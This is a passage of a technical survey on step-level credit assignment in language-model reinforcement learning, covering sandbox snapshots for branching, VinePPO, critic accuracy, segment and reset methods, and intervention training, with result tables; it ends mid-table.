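| Full sandbox snapshot | Files and program memory | Websites and other remote services |
| Replaying earlier actions | Whatever the same actions produce again | Anything that depends on timing or has changed since |

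Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain why files and program memory must be restored together. If the software rolls back only the files, a running program's memory still holds contents that are no longer on disk, and if it rolls back only the program, the program resumes with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) show how much a partial restore can lose. They built a repair task in which some of the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. They saved the sandbox partway through and gave new agents the same token budget to finish the task. Agents that started from the full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts. Agents that started from only the saved code changes failed all five, as did agents that started from scratch. On another task, where the useful progress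 was in the repository, restoring the code changes was enough in all four attempts.

Those new agents got the machine without the earlier conversation, so they were not siblings in the sense needed for branch credit. Siblings must start from the same machine state and the same conversation, both captured at the same moment. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk and the conversation together after every turn of a coding agent. It branches only between turns, because a machine state from the middle of a turn has no matching conversation. It doesn't save program memory, which works only because it bans background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends.

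Replaying the agent's earlier actions requires no snapshot, but it is slow and may end in a different state. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, train agents that operate graphical interfaces, where loading times and animations can change the result of the same clicks. In their two environments, restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 11 to 16 seconds. Their snapshots preserve browser memory but not network connections, so each branch has to reconnect. They compare observations and task scores before and after a restore, but caution that passing these checks doesn't prove the two states are equivalent.

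### Snapshots in Branching Policy Optimization

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made snapshots part of the training algorithm. The method, BPO, runs one rollout to the end, saving the sandbox at selected steps, and restores the saved copy for each sibling rollout.

For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, BPO writes the simulator's state to a file. For SWE-bench Verified, it saves layers of file changes in the container that holds each code repository.

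A snapshot took 42 milliseconds in WebShop, a simulated online shop, 138 milliseconds in ALFWorld and 1.9 seconds in SWE-bench. Average rollouts took about 11, 9 and 182 seconds, respectively. Saving and restoring snapshots for branching added between 0.6% and 4.2% to rollout time, excluding the time spent generating the extra continuations.

BPO's mathematical guarantees assume that a restored sandbox responds to every action with the same probabilities as the original. The responses themselves can differ, because credit is an average over chance events. The assumption is plausible for ALFWorld, where the simulator holds the whole environment. It is less certain for SWE-bench, because layers of file changes don't include the memory of running programs. If an agent had started a server before the branch point, its siblings might have the server's files without the server running.

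### What a snapshot can't restore

A sandbox snapshot doesn't capture anything outside the sandbox. Zhang's examples are services that time out or limit the number of requests, web pages that change between visits or differ between visitors, and users whose replies are unpredictable.

Branches can be compared fairly in a random environment as long as the odds are the same for each branch. If a website shuffles its search results at random on every visit, the differences average out. But if two branches share an account that allows 100 requests an hour and the first uses 95 of them, the second may fail because of the limit, and the comparison will wrongly attribute the failure to its step. Similarly, a person who has answered a question in one branch will remember it when the next branch asks again.

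*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for remote services. The system records how to undo each supported change, for example by keeping the old values of the database rows it overwrites. To restore an earlier state, it applies the undo steps in reverse order. It refuses requests that it can't make reversible, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data. If a service can undo changes but can't keep separate copies, the system blocks new branches from using it, since they would interfere with the original branch.

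Planarian also keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts after a rollback. This memory helps the agent recover from a mistake, but it would invalidate a credit comparison because the later branch would start from a different prefix.

Another option, suggested by *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), is to delay outside actions until the system decides which branch to keep, then discard those from the other branches. That could work for an email that needs no reply, but not for a web request whose response determines the agent's next step.

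### A checklist for reporting a replay

Most of these points come from Zhang's template for credit claims and Matteson's recommendations. The last follows from the problem of shared services.

- **State:** which parts the software restored (text, cache, files, program memory, remote services), and which it did not.
- **Comparison:** the step, the alternative, the policy that wrote the continuations, and the verifier that scored them.
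- **Randomness:** whether branches shared random seeds or used fresh ones.
- **Sample size:** the number of continuations per branch, the uncertainty in the credit, and whether the researchers fixed K and any threshold in advance.
- **Replay noise:** how often identical branches from the same state gave different credits.
- **Calibration:** for a cheaper method such as re-feeding, how its credits compare with those from a more exact restore on a sample of steps.
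- **Interference:** which accounts or services the branches shared, and the order in which they ran.

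## Scoring every step with fresh continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which uses branches to assign credit to every step of every rollout. It keeps most of PPO but estimates values by sampling continuations instead of training a value network. It beat PPO on short maths solutions, and later studies have found similar faults in value networks on longer ones. But scoring every step takes a lot of compute as solutions get longer, so other methods use longer steps or fewer branch points.

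### From a rollout to step credits

For each rollout, the training software does the following:

1. Split the rollout into steps. In GSM8K, each line is a step. In MATH, a set of competition problems, the software splits at line breaks and punctuation but never inside a formula. If a step is still longer than 100 characters, it looks for a further break, such as an equals sign.
2. Feed the prefix before each step back to the current policy and sample K continuations to the end.
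3. Average their rewards to estimate the value of that prefix.
4. Credit the step with the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. For the last step, use the rollout's actual reward as the value after it.
5. Give that credit to every token in the step, then update the policy as PPO would.

In symbols, with sᵢ for the prefix before step i and Rₖ for the reward of continuation k:

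V̂(sᵢ) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

credit for step i = V̂(sᵢ₊₁) − V̂(sᵢ)

The policy never trains on the continuations. They have no step credits of their own, and computing those would take another round of sampling. Zhang classes VinePPO as a token-level method, but in the experiments all the tokens in a step share the same credit.

Suppose the problem is to find the perimeter of a rectangle that has an area of 40 square centimetres and is 3 centimetres longer than it is wide. The answer is 26 centimetres. The table shows the scores for one failed attempt, with K = 9 and invented success counts.

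| Step | Successes from the prefix before it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the width be w, so the length is w + 3. | 5 of 9 | 0 |
| 2. Then w² + 3w − 40 = 0. | 5 of 9 | +0.11 |
| 3. This factors as (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0. | 6 of 9 | +0.22 |
| 4. The width is 5 and the length is 8. | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| 5. The perimeter is 5 + 8 = 13. | 8 of 9 | −0.89 |

The credits add up to −0.56. Broadcast credit with the same baseline would give −0.56 to every token, including those in the correct factorization. VinePPO instead assigns the blame to the last step, where the model did not double the sum. This takes 45 continuations, nine from each of five prefixes.

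The +0.11 for step 2 comes from one extra success in nine continuations, which could easily be luck. When the chance of success is 50%, sampling error alone gives a step's credit a standard deviation of about 0.24.

Each estimate is used twice, as the value after one step and the value before the next, so an unlucky sample produces two errors in opposite directions. If only three continuations had succeeded from the prefix before step 3, step 2 would have received −0.22 and step 3 +0.56. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a real solution with this pattern. While combining two fractions, the model writes two lines that receive −0.3 and +0.4, though they consider neither line meaningfully wrong or insightful. One low estimate at the point between the lines could explain both scores.

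### VinePPO against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on GSM8K and MATH with two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions from the dataset. During reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight solutions per question on each of eight passes through the data, 64 in total. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1. VinePPO used K = 9 and the settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO.

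VinePPO achieved the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. Every method trained on the same number of solutions, but VinePPO generated far more text because its continuations don't count towards that number. Training time is therefore a better basis for comparison.

| Training on MATH | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
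|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time needed to reach PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

VinePPO's iterations were up to five times slower for the 1.1B model and up to twice as slow for the 7B model, but it needed so few of them that it still finished first. The figures for the 7B model are consistent with each other. For the 1.1B model, the average step times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times, not the reported 3.0, though VinePPO is faster by either figure. It also avoids the memory needed for a value network, which was 112 GB for the 7B model.

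Raising K to 9 also helped with RhoMath 1.1B. Each iteration took longer, but accuracy rose faster even in wall-clock time.

The VinePPO paper attributes the method's lead over PPO entirely to better value estimates, since the other settings were kept the same. But by the paper's own formulas, the two methods also calculated credit from values differently. The best PPO setting credited each token with R − V(s), the final reward minus the predicted value of the prefix, while VinePPO used the change in value across a step. With exact values, both are right on average, but R − V(s) also includes randomness from everything generated later. PPO's credits would therefore have been noisier even with a perfect value network, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of better value estimates from the effect of the credit formula.

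Most step credits were at or near zero. In one eight-step solution to a problem about finding the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six received 0.0. VinePPO leaves steps with zero credit out of the update. The VinePPO paper suggests this is why the method reached a given accuracy while drifting less from the starting model.

These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and their responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. After PPO training, DeepSeekMath 7B solved 42.8% of the MATH test problems. Recent 30-billion-parameter models solve about 90% of AIME problems, which are harder, before any further training.

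### Why learned value networks fail

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how well PPO's value network predicts success partway through a solution. They sampled 256 continuations from each prefix and treated their average reward as the true value. The standard error of that average is at most about 0.03.

In a ranking task, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value network gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the network for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH did little better than the 20% accuracy expected from random guessing, while the accuracy of VinePPO's estimates was consistently high.

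The network's predictions also got worse later in a solution. The authors suggest this is because late prefixes are more varied and less like the training data. During training, the share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65%, compared with 70 to 90% for VinePPO. With K = 9, VinePPO's estimates are spaced 0.11 apart, so none of them can fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Its score must therefore come largely from prefixes where the outcome is nearly settled.

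These networks scored well on a standard measure, as their predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variance in value. A network can score well on this measure by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same solution.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found evidence of this. They trained a value network, or critic, the extra network that PPO uses, on rollouts from a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then compared its predictions at about 5,000 intermediate points in maths solutions with the average reward of 20 continuations from each point. On unseen problems, the critic's average error was 0.161, only slightly lower than the 0.164 from predicting the question's average reward at every point, as GRPO in effect does.

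Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. PPO usually trains the critic to predict the same final reward R at every token of a response. If its predictions are v₁ to v_T and their mean is v̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response. Each response therefore pushes the critic to predict the same value throughout, even if the true value jumped partway through. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still give the lowest total error, because different responses pass through different prefixes. But training data is limited, and neighbouring prefixes are so alike that their updates are mostly redundant. When Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three well-separated points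 per response, its squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

The problem persists in newer models and longer responses. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and ran 128 continuations from each of nine points along a response. PPO's critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the measured success rate fell by 99 percentage points after the model wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

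These measurements also suggest that long stretches of a response have little effect on its chance of success. At the last PPO checkpoint, the success rate changed by more than one standard error in only 33% of the intervals, each a tenth of a response long, and noise alone can cause a change of that size.

Better critics may make some of VinePPO's sampling unnecessary. Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic to predict the change in value at each token and add up the changes, which requires no extra rollouts. This raised the 8B model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9%. In a controlled test, though, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 51.2% for a standard critic, so better tracking of individual steps may not explain the whole gain. Learned critics also remain in use at larger scale, and *S3AC* (2026)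 cites two systems that train large models with PPO. VinePPO's lead over the standard critic doesn't show that it would beat the redesigned ones.

### How long a step should be

VinePPO divides a response into steps based on the layout of the text, but a step can be any stretch of tokens. Making every token a step gives the finest credit but requires the most sampling. Treating the whole response as one step gives broadcast credit, where every token receives the final reward minus the value of the prompt.

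Shorter steps are harder to measure because halving a step tends to reduce the change in value across it, while the sampling error stays about the same. A longer step gives a clearer signal, but good and bad tokens within it get the same credit.

In *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose segment boundaries according to how certain the policy was. SPO identifies tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, and in the standard version for short solutions, each segment contains five of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a token that the policy picks with probability p can't have an advantage larger than 1 − p, because the value before it already includes the probability of picking it. Sampling continuations within a stretch of near-certain tokens is therefore usually of little use.

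In one example, the model has to calculate the cost of 24 maple trees at $300 each but writes 600 × $300. The 6 in 600 is a low-probability token, so the model is uncertain at the point where it makes the error.

Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K with nine continuations per boundary. SPO reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also scored higher than VinePPO, and it spent less time generating text because it measured fewer prefixes. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, it roughly matched VinePPO while using far fewer segments.

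Segments with two uncertain tokens did only slightly better than segments with five, but segments with 100 did much worse. Splitting by uncertainty worked better than splitting at line breaks or into segments of equal length, even though it used the fewest continuations.

Some of SPO's gain came from a filter that applies each segment's credit only to the uncertain tokens. Without the filter, SPO's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.0%. Adding it to ordinary GRPO, which uses no continuations, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. Branching therefore added about 9 points without the filter but only about 3 with it. Besides reducing noise, the filter may change the average direction of training because, like clipping, it removes some of the token updates that would otherwise cancel each other.

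### Long reasoning traces

The number of continuation tokens needed to score every step grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. Suppose steps are 50 tokens long, K is 9, and each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original rollout. Scoring a 400-token solution then takes about 16,000 tokens of continuations. A 20,000-token solution has 50 times as many boundaries, and its continuations are about 50 times longer on average, so it takes about 36 million tokens.

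Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning experiments because they considered it impractical. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) adds that much of the sampling would be of little use, because estimates from early prefixes are noisy and those from late prefixes approach the final reward, which broadcast credit already uses.

For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues developed a version called SPO-tree. It uses fixed segments of 600 tokens and branches six ways at each of three levels, giving 216 complete solutions per question. Each segment's value is the average reward of the solutions that pass through it, and its credit is that value minus the average for its siblings. Unlike VinePPO, SPO-tree also trains on the branches it uses to measure value.

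The SPO-tree experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long solutions. Training responses were limited to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems at different token limits during testing.

| Approximate token limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
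| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The model trained with SPO-tree solved 11.6 percentage points more of the problems than the other trained model at the shortest limit, but less than one point more at the longest. Most of the benefit therefore came from reaching the answer in fewer tokens.

Experiments with larger models and longer traces have used much coarser measurements. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) cuts each rollout once, 90% of the way through its reasoning, and samples eight continuations. It replaces the rollout's reward with the average reward of the continuations and then runs GRPO as usual. This roughly doubles the computation spent on rollouts.

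Averaging over several endings scores the reasoning more fairly than relying on a single ending, which may be lucky or unlucky. Among short, correct solutions to hard problems, continuations from 90% of the way through succeeded only 74% of the time on average, so some of the original answers had been partly guesses.

Training Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, in this way raised its AIME 2026 score from 89.6% to 95.4%. GRPO reached 91.5%, or 91.9% with eight times as many rollouts. The gain over GRPO is only about one problem on a 30-problem exam, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using AIME scores. With a Qwen model of the same size, the gain was one point. On coding, the method beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and trailed by 0.2 points in the fourth.

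Every token in a rollout still gets the same credit, so these experiments test whether continuations give a better reward for long traces, not whether scoring individual steps helps. The position of the cut matters because the fresh continuations don't depend on what the original rollout wrote after it. Tokens after the cut therefore get no useful training signal on average, by the same cancellation argument that makes broadcast credit unbiased. A cut at the start would leave the whole response without a useful signal, and Qian and colleagues found that cuts in the first quarter made the model worse than it was before training.

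They partly make up for the missing signal by training on some of the continuations. If a rollout receives positive credit but ends with a wrong answer, they replace it with a continuation that ends with a correct answer.

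## Restarting from one step of a failed attempt

VinePPO samples continuations to measure the value of a prefix and then discards them. A design that needs less compute picks one point in a failed attempt, samples a group of new endings from there, and trains on those endings. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) develops two versions. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts from a random step. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to identify its first wrong step and restarts just before it.

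### From one failure to two groups

In both versions, the model writes its solution as a series of "thoughts". The prompt asks for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, and generation pauses after each. A solution has at most 20 thoughts of up to 256 tokens, and a reset always falls between two of them. For each problem, the training software does the following:

1. Sample attempts from the prompt until one fails. Set this attempt, the *seed*, aside.
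2. Fill an ordinary group of four attempts from the prompt, including any successes that came before the seed.
3. Choose a thought in the seed. RRPO picks one at random. SRPO shows the model its numbered thoughts, tells it that the final answer is wrong, and asks for the first thought it can't justify.
4. Keep the thoughts before the chosen one and sample four new endings from that prefix.
5. Calculate GRPO credits within each group, using the version that divides by the standard deviation.
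6. Update the policy on both groups, but in the reset group use only the tokens after the reset.

Suppose the seed is the failed rectangle solution from the VinePPO example, in which the model found sides of 5 and 8 but gave the perimeter as 13. If the model finds the mistake, SRPO restarts after the fourth step. Suppose three of the four new endings give 26 and the other gives 13 again. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct ending gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update doesn't include the seed, so the mistake becomes less likely only because a new ending repeated it.

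Leaving the shared prefix out of the update is called *masking*. If every token counted equally, the prefix would get no net update even without masking, because the credits in a group add up to zero. But Samanta and colleagues divide each rollout's update by its length, which with masking is the length of the ending alone, so each remaining token counts for more. On coding problems where both groups provided a signal, tokens in the new endings typically received 1.21 times as much gradient as tokens in ordinary rollouts. The shorter length explains much of this, so the figure doesn't show that credit reaches the right tokens.

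All the text in an ending still receives the same credit. Comparing endings from the same prefix is a fair test of whole endings, by the conditions in Zhang's Proposition 1, but it can't separate the effect of the first new thought from the effects of those that follow. That would take several endings for each new thought. The reset shortens the stretch of text that shares a reward, and it changes the baseline to the success rate from the reset point instead of from the prompt.

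The model's diagnosis only affects where new samples start. Credit depends on the rewards, including any earned by a hack, so a wrong diagnosis wastes samples but doesn't by itself reinforce a bad step. *Cliff* (2026) depends much more on the diagnosis. It samples no new endings, but raises the credit of everything before the first mistake in a failed attempt and gives negative credit to everything from the mistake onwards. Misidentifying the first mistake therefore directly changes which steps training strengthens.

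Resets also change what training optimizes. Apart from scaling, the reset group trains the policy to succeed from prefixes of failed attempts, whereas the real task starts from the prompt. The ordinary group trains on the real task, and it is the only group that trains the model to write good openings. Samanta and colleagues tried dropping it and sampling either eight endings from one prefix or four from each of two prefixes. The version with an ordinary group scored highest on most benchmarks for both models they trained.

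Excluding the seed biases the ordinary group toward successes, because the seed is always a failed attempt. The exclusion was intended to keep the group a fair random sample. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the four attempts in the group succeed about 62% of the time on average. With right-or-wrong rewards, this bias affects only how much weight the problem gets.

### What an oracle would add

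The case for choosing the reset point carefully rests on a theorem about conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's algorithm. In each round, the learner restarts from states that its policy visits, tries random actions there, and lets the policy finish. It uses the results to estimate the value of every action and find the *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. The learner then follows the greedy policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. α must be small because the estimates describe the states that the old policy visits, and a different policy will visit different ones.

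Samanta and colleagues call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, a preset threshold. They write p for the fraction of visited states that are improvable. If an oracle can identify improvable states, the learner can use all its rollouts on them and change the policy only there.

| | Random resets | Resets chosen by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | N₀ / (τ²p²) | N₀ / τ² |
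| Guaranteed improvement per round | τ²p² / (8HR) | τ²p / (16HR) |

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and R is the largest possible reward for a single step. N₀ is the same in both columns and grows with the number of possible actions.

If one in ten visited states is improvable, p is 0.1 and the oracle reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100. With random resets, nine in ten samples come from states where there may be almost nothing to gain, so the average gain can be as small as 0.1τ. Measuring a gain ten times smaller against the same noise takes 100 times as many samples.

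The oracle also lets the learner safely take a larger step α, because a policy that changes in only a tenth of the states it visits will not drift far from familiar ones. The larger step raises the improvement per round by a factor of order 1/p, which is 10 here. The proof for the oracle version has a worse constant, 16 instead of 8, so the guaranteed improvement is 5 times as large.

These figures compare guarantees, and actual gains may differ less. The gap is widest when the other states offer almost no improvement. If many of them fall just short of the threshold, random resets do better than the table suggests. Samanta and colleagues also construct a one-step problem in which the simple average used by their random-reset learner cannot avoid the factor of p². A more sophisticated learner might avoid it, even without an oracle.

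The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the learner has a finite list of candidate value functions that includes the true one. The theorem covers a single round of improvement. The oracle is always correct and takes little compute to query, but with p = 0.1 the learner still has to query it on about ten states to find an improvable one.

Two further assumptions fit language models badly. First, the learner tries actions uniformly at random, and the number of samples it needs grows with the number of possible actions, which is enormous when an action is a thought of up to 256 tokens. Second, the improved policy needs the oracle while it runs, to know where to behave differently, whereas SRPO changes weights that affect the model's behaviour everywhere. The theorem is a good reason to try targeted resets, but it doesn't guarantee that SRPO will work.

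Finding the first error is also different from finding an improvable state. In the rectangle example, the policy succeeded about 89% of the time from the prefix before the slip. No action there can have an advantage above about 0.11, so an oracle with a threshold of 0.2 would reject that state even though the slip was correctly identified. The oracle would also accept some states in successful attempts, but SRPO never resets to those.

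### How well models find their own errors

Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with SRPO on coding problems, then checked its diagnoses by using Claude Opus 4.5 to mark where each failed attempt went wrong. About half of the model's resets came at or before the marked step, leaving a clean prefix, while the rest came after it and kept the error. At least one of four new endings succeeded for 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of the others. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that clean prefixes led to a correction 2.7 times as often on average, a larger gap.

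Neither comparison isolates the effect of the error. Clean prefixes tend to be shorter, which leaves more of the solution to redo, and they may come from easier problems. *PIVOT* (2026) includes a tighter test on agents that work from images, restoring the same failed attempts either at the pivotal step identified by a solver or one step later. Restarting one step later made the gains collapse in all five environments.

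Restarting from a step after the mistake can still teach the model to recover from it, though this is different from learning to avoid it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) deliberately restarts a model from its own unsafe reasoning so that it learns to return to a safe answer.

Many reset groups provided no training signal because all four endings had the same outcome, which made their credits zero. On the coding problems, this happened in 87.5% of reset groups at the first update and 65.6% at the eleventh and last, as the success rate of individual endings rose from 3.9% to 12.5%. Among ordinary groups, the share with no signal ranged from 31% to 66%. Some of the difference is unavoidable because resets start from attempts that have already failed.

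OLMo also wrote no analysis in 98% of its diagnoses, replying with just a step number. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that a stronger model that reads the attempt carefully would do much better. They took 47 failed attempts by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, restored the agent's state at various steps, and ran an average of 331 continuations per attempt to measure how the chance of success changed. They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake.

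The judge picked the step where the chance of success fell most in only 7 of its 188 answers. In 26 answers it found no mistake. In 66% of the other 162, it picked a step where the measured success rate didn't fall. In 43 answers it picked a step reached when the agent's chance of success was already below 15%, with 95% confidence, so nearly all new endings sampled from there would fail.

A label can be right even if the success rate is the same before and after the step, because a mistake that the policy makes almost every time has an advantage close to zero. Sampling noise could also hide a small drop, though only 4 of the 95 labelled steps that the researchers measured directly showed a drop of 0.2 or more. Whether or not the label is right, if the success rate is the same on both sides of a step, the current policy gains nothing on average from restarting just before it.

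### SRPO against GRPO

Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 400 olympiad maths problems, then tested them on ten benchmarks in maths, science, strategy and common sense. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. The table shows accuracy in per cent on some of these benchmarks, averaged over three training runs. SCoRe trains the model to improve on a first attempt that it can see, and Critique-GRPO adds attempts rewritten in response to a critique.

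| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SCoRe | Critique-GRPO | SPO-tree | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad maths | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, HMMT (competition maths) | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 78.0 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
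| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 29.0 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 29.5 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

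With Qwen, no method beat the untrained model on olympiad maths, the kind of problem used in training, while SRPO gained 19 points in physics. Samanta and colleagues present the gains outside olympiad maths as generalization, but if better credit for steps in maths solutions were the cause, the maths scores should have risen too. Part of the gain may come from something else, such as practice at writing in separate thoughts.

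The scores also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation on CommonsenseQA was 16.7 points for GRPO with Qwen and 25.7 for RRPO with OLMo. How RRPO compared with GRPO depended on the model, although Samanta and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. RRPO's random resets achieved most of SRPO's lead over GRPO in common sense, materials science and physics with Qwen, but scored well below GRPO on all three with OLMo. The benefit of choosing the reset point is therefore much clearer for OLMo. SRPO's standard deviations with OLMo were also at most 2 points on these three benchmarks.

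The coding experiment gives better evidence. Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, rewarding it for the fraction of tests its programs passed, and evaluated it on other tests for the same problems. SRPO reached a given pass rate 2 to 3 times faster than GRPO and finished with a higher one. RRPO performed about the same as GRPO, so SRPO's advantage came from its choice of reset point. The evaluation reused the training problems, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones.

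Each method used eight rollouts per problem to roughly match compute. SRPO split these into four full attempts and four endings. Over one pass through the coding problems, SRPO processed 8.75 million tokens, compared with 8.10 million for GRPO and 9.94 million for RRPO. These totals cover only the two groups and leave out the discarded seeds.

Training with SRPO took 5.2 hours, compared with 3.4 for GRPO, because the new endings can't start until the model has finished a failed attempt and diagnosed it. If the reported speedup is measured in updates, the speedup in training time is about 1.3 to 2 times.

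### Writing the replacement step

Resampling can only find steps that the policy already sometimes takes. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where that isn't enough. In InT, short for intervention training, the model compares its failed attempt with a human-written solution, finds the first error in the attempt, and writes a single step to replace it. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while the attempts average nearly 7,000. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer.

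They tested this on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table shows the results when the model continued from different starting points, with 32 new rollouts per problem.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The prefix before the first error | 0.073% | 31 |
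| The same prefix plus the original error | 0.071% | 29 |
| The same prefix plus a replacement written without the human solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| The same prefix plus a replacement written with the human solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Restarting from just before the error barely helped. A reset group of four endings from that point would contain a success at most 0.3% of the time on average, so a model trained with SRPO would learn almost nothing from these problems. With a replacement step, the success rate was about 20 times higher. Most of this increase depended on the human solution, since replacements written without it only roughly doubled the rate.

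If the policy has solved a hard problem at least once, new attempts can also start partway through a successful one. In an example from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a model solved a geometry problem in 2 of 8 attempts from the prompt and in 4 of 8 from the prefix of a successful attempt.

InT uses the new endings to filter replacements, not to calculate credit. It keeps a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds, which left 1,076 problems. The model then learns by imitation to write the original prefix followed by the replacement, before ordinary GRPO training.

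Here the model is trained on the prefix instead of having it masked. Imitation has no ordinary group of rollouts to train the opening of a solution, and a replacement step is useful only if the model reaches the point where it applies. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once after imitating the prefix and the replacement, and 162 when the prefix was left out. When it imitated the successful ending as well as the prefix and replacement, it solved 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying complete solutions narrows the range of endings the model will try later.

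After GRPO training, the InT model scored 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. GRPO alone raised the score from 11.7% to 23.5%, so most of the gain came from GRPO. The difference between the two final scores is less than one problem. Yang and colleagues report average scores of 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO alone, but those averages include the training problems. Without them, the averages on the four test benchmarks are 34.9 and 32.0.

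The gain was much larger on the training problems, where average reward reached 28.8%, compared with 13.5% for GRPO alone. Imitating the human solutions in full before GRPO left the model with an average of 21.2 on the four test benchmarks, below the 25.1 it had before any training.

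## Building a tree of rollouts and comparing siblings

SRPO compares endings from a single reset point. If a method forks a rollout at several points, the rollouts form a tree, and the method can compare siblings at every fork. Each ending then helps to measure every prefix that leads to it. Most tree methods, like SPO-tree, also train on the endings. They differ in what they compare a branch with and in how much weight they give to text that several rollouts share.

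### One tree with eight endings

The task is again to sum the numbers from 1 to 20. The model writes an opening sentence, and the software samples two different next steps from there. In the left branch, the model groups the numbers into pairs that add up to 21. In the right branch, it starts adding them one by one. The software then samples four endings from each branch. Three of the left endings reach the correct answer, 210, but only one of the right endings does.

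| Part of the tree | Rollouts through it | Correct | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
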